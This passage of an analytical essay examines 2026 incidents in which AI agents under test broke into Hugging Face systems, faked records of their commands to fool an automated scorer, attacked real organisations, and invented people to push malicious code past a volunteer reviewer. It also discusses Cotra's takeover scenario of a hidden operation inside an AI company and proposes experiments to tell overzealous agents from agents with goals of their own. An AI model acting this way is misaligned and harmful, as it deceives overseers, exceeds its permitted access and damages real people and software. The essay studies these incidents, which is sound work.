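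Some of the agents also acted on ethical concerns. One refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. Another continued but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request access to data, and dropped the idea after it was vetoed as manipulation. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none that told one.

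### Halfway to a takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, drew a much more alarming conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. In the cheating known from six months earlier, single agents altered a test or looked up an answer. Cotra writes that the attack feels "more than 50% of the way" from there to a full AI takeover. She thinks another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could motivate agents to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. They might then draw in newer models, weaken the company's security, and gradually gain control of its research.

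One reader of her essay doubted that "rogue agency" was the best description. The reader suggested that the system might simply be trying very hard to complete its task, and using communication and concealment to do so.

The agents tampered with records of their own actions. In at least 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. In every case they saw, the agent's stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer. That favours the reader's interpretation, but Cotra makes the good point that the same methods would affect the records people rely on. The agents weren't trying to hide from humans, and could have tried much harder if they had been.

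Her estimate of the distance to a takeover is, as she makes clear, an impression, and nobody has a way to measure that distance. The hidden operation she describes also requires agents to have a reason to keep going when there are no more tests to pass, and the July agents didn't clearly have one. Better tests and stricter separation would remove most of the danger if those agents were only overzealous, but would only delay it if they were developing a loyalty to one another that extended beyond any test. The break-in at Hugging Face was the same in either case, but which explanation is right affects how worried we should be about the next model.

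### The British tests

Later the same month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar but smaller incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see what the models could do. In ten runs, an agent took actions against real people or organisations.

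| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The 21% probably overstates how often Mythos 5 would do this independently. Most of the actions stemmed from one agent's activity. That agent left accounts and instructions in public for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

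In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer who reviewed changes, and when somebody challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The volunteer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI concludes that the agent did all this to complete its assigned task. Nobody told it to deceive anyone, and the deception was a by-product of its search for a solution. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior", which brings to mind a genie that grants a wish in a way its owner never wanted.

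As at OpenAI, a mistake in the set-up contributed. In a number of runs, the instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. But the mistake is only part of the explanation, because the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly.

Clearer rules might not have been enough either. AISI says it hadn't specifically told the agent not to exploit its internet access or manipulate people, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction. But according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents caught in new breaches when tested*, OpenAI said that both actions by its own model used the internet in ways the prompt had forbidden. This is less comforting than the shutdown tests, where a clear enough instruction seemed at first to solve the problem.

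It is also uncertain whether the agents thought their targets were real, and AISI's evidence on this is mixed. An agent that attacked a real company while believing it was a fictional one in an exercise was mistaken about the facts, and its aims may not be at fault.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests and found three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that the oldest of the three models, Opus 4.7, recognised that it had reached real systems and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be a real attack, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The newest, a research prototype, concluded that the target was real and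 stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

We can learn little from the low rate, because most of the models presumably never had the chance to reach a real target. The differences between the three are more interesting, though they come from a handful of cases. The newest model behaved best, which is not what we would expect if capability alone made an AI ruthless. Opus 4.7 is the most troubling, because ignorance can't excuse what it did. Even so, nothing suggests that it sought the organisation's data for any purpose beyond the exercise.

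If the volunteer who reviewed the malicious code had approved it, the damage to real software would have been the same whether the agent wanted to control the world or only to finish an exercise. The agent's goal matters more for what happens afterwards. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the first alert. An agent with a lasting goal of its own would have had a reason to prevent this or to break out of its test environment, but AISI reported no attempt to do either.

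### Observations that would separate the readings

The simplest way to distinguish an overzealous agent from one with a goal of its own is to let it succeed and leave it running. An overzealous agent should have no further use for passwords and computing power once it has passed, whereas an agent with its own goal would have reason to keep them. We don't know what the agents in July would have done after deceiving the scorer, because a process outside their control apparently ended many of the runs on the message board at once.

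If an agent gave up its stolen access after finishing a task, that would be weaker evidence about whether it has a goal of its own than if it kept the access. Suppose we think it equally likely that the agent is merely overzealous or has its own goal. Suppose also that an overzealous agent would keep the access in 5% of trials, out of habit, while an agent with its own goal would keep it in only 40%, because it would usually suspect a test and behave well. If the agent keeps the access, the probability that it has its own goal rises from 50% to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05), or 89%. If it gives the access up, the probability falls only to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.95), or 39%.

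Researchers could also vary the task. If agents gather resources only when a task is impossible or badly specified, the task is probably the cause. If the same model tries to copy itself to other computers while hacking, translating poems and booking hotels, it probably has an aim that none of those tasks gave it. The evidence would be stronger still if an agent accepted a worse result on its assigned task to gain something useful only later. The sacrifices on the message board came close to this, but they were for a test that other agents were still taking. We would learn more by giving an agent the chance to help its peers with something that isn't scored.

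It also matters how the behaviour arose. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR proposed asking whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning strengthened the misbehaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigation of the July attack covered neither question. If developers could trace the attack to training that rewarded agents for passing flawed tests, and the behaviour disappeared when they repaired the tests, excessive zeal would be the better explanation. If the behaviour persisted in models that had never earned reward by cheating or by helping other agents, developers would have to look for a goal that nobody had rewarded.
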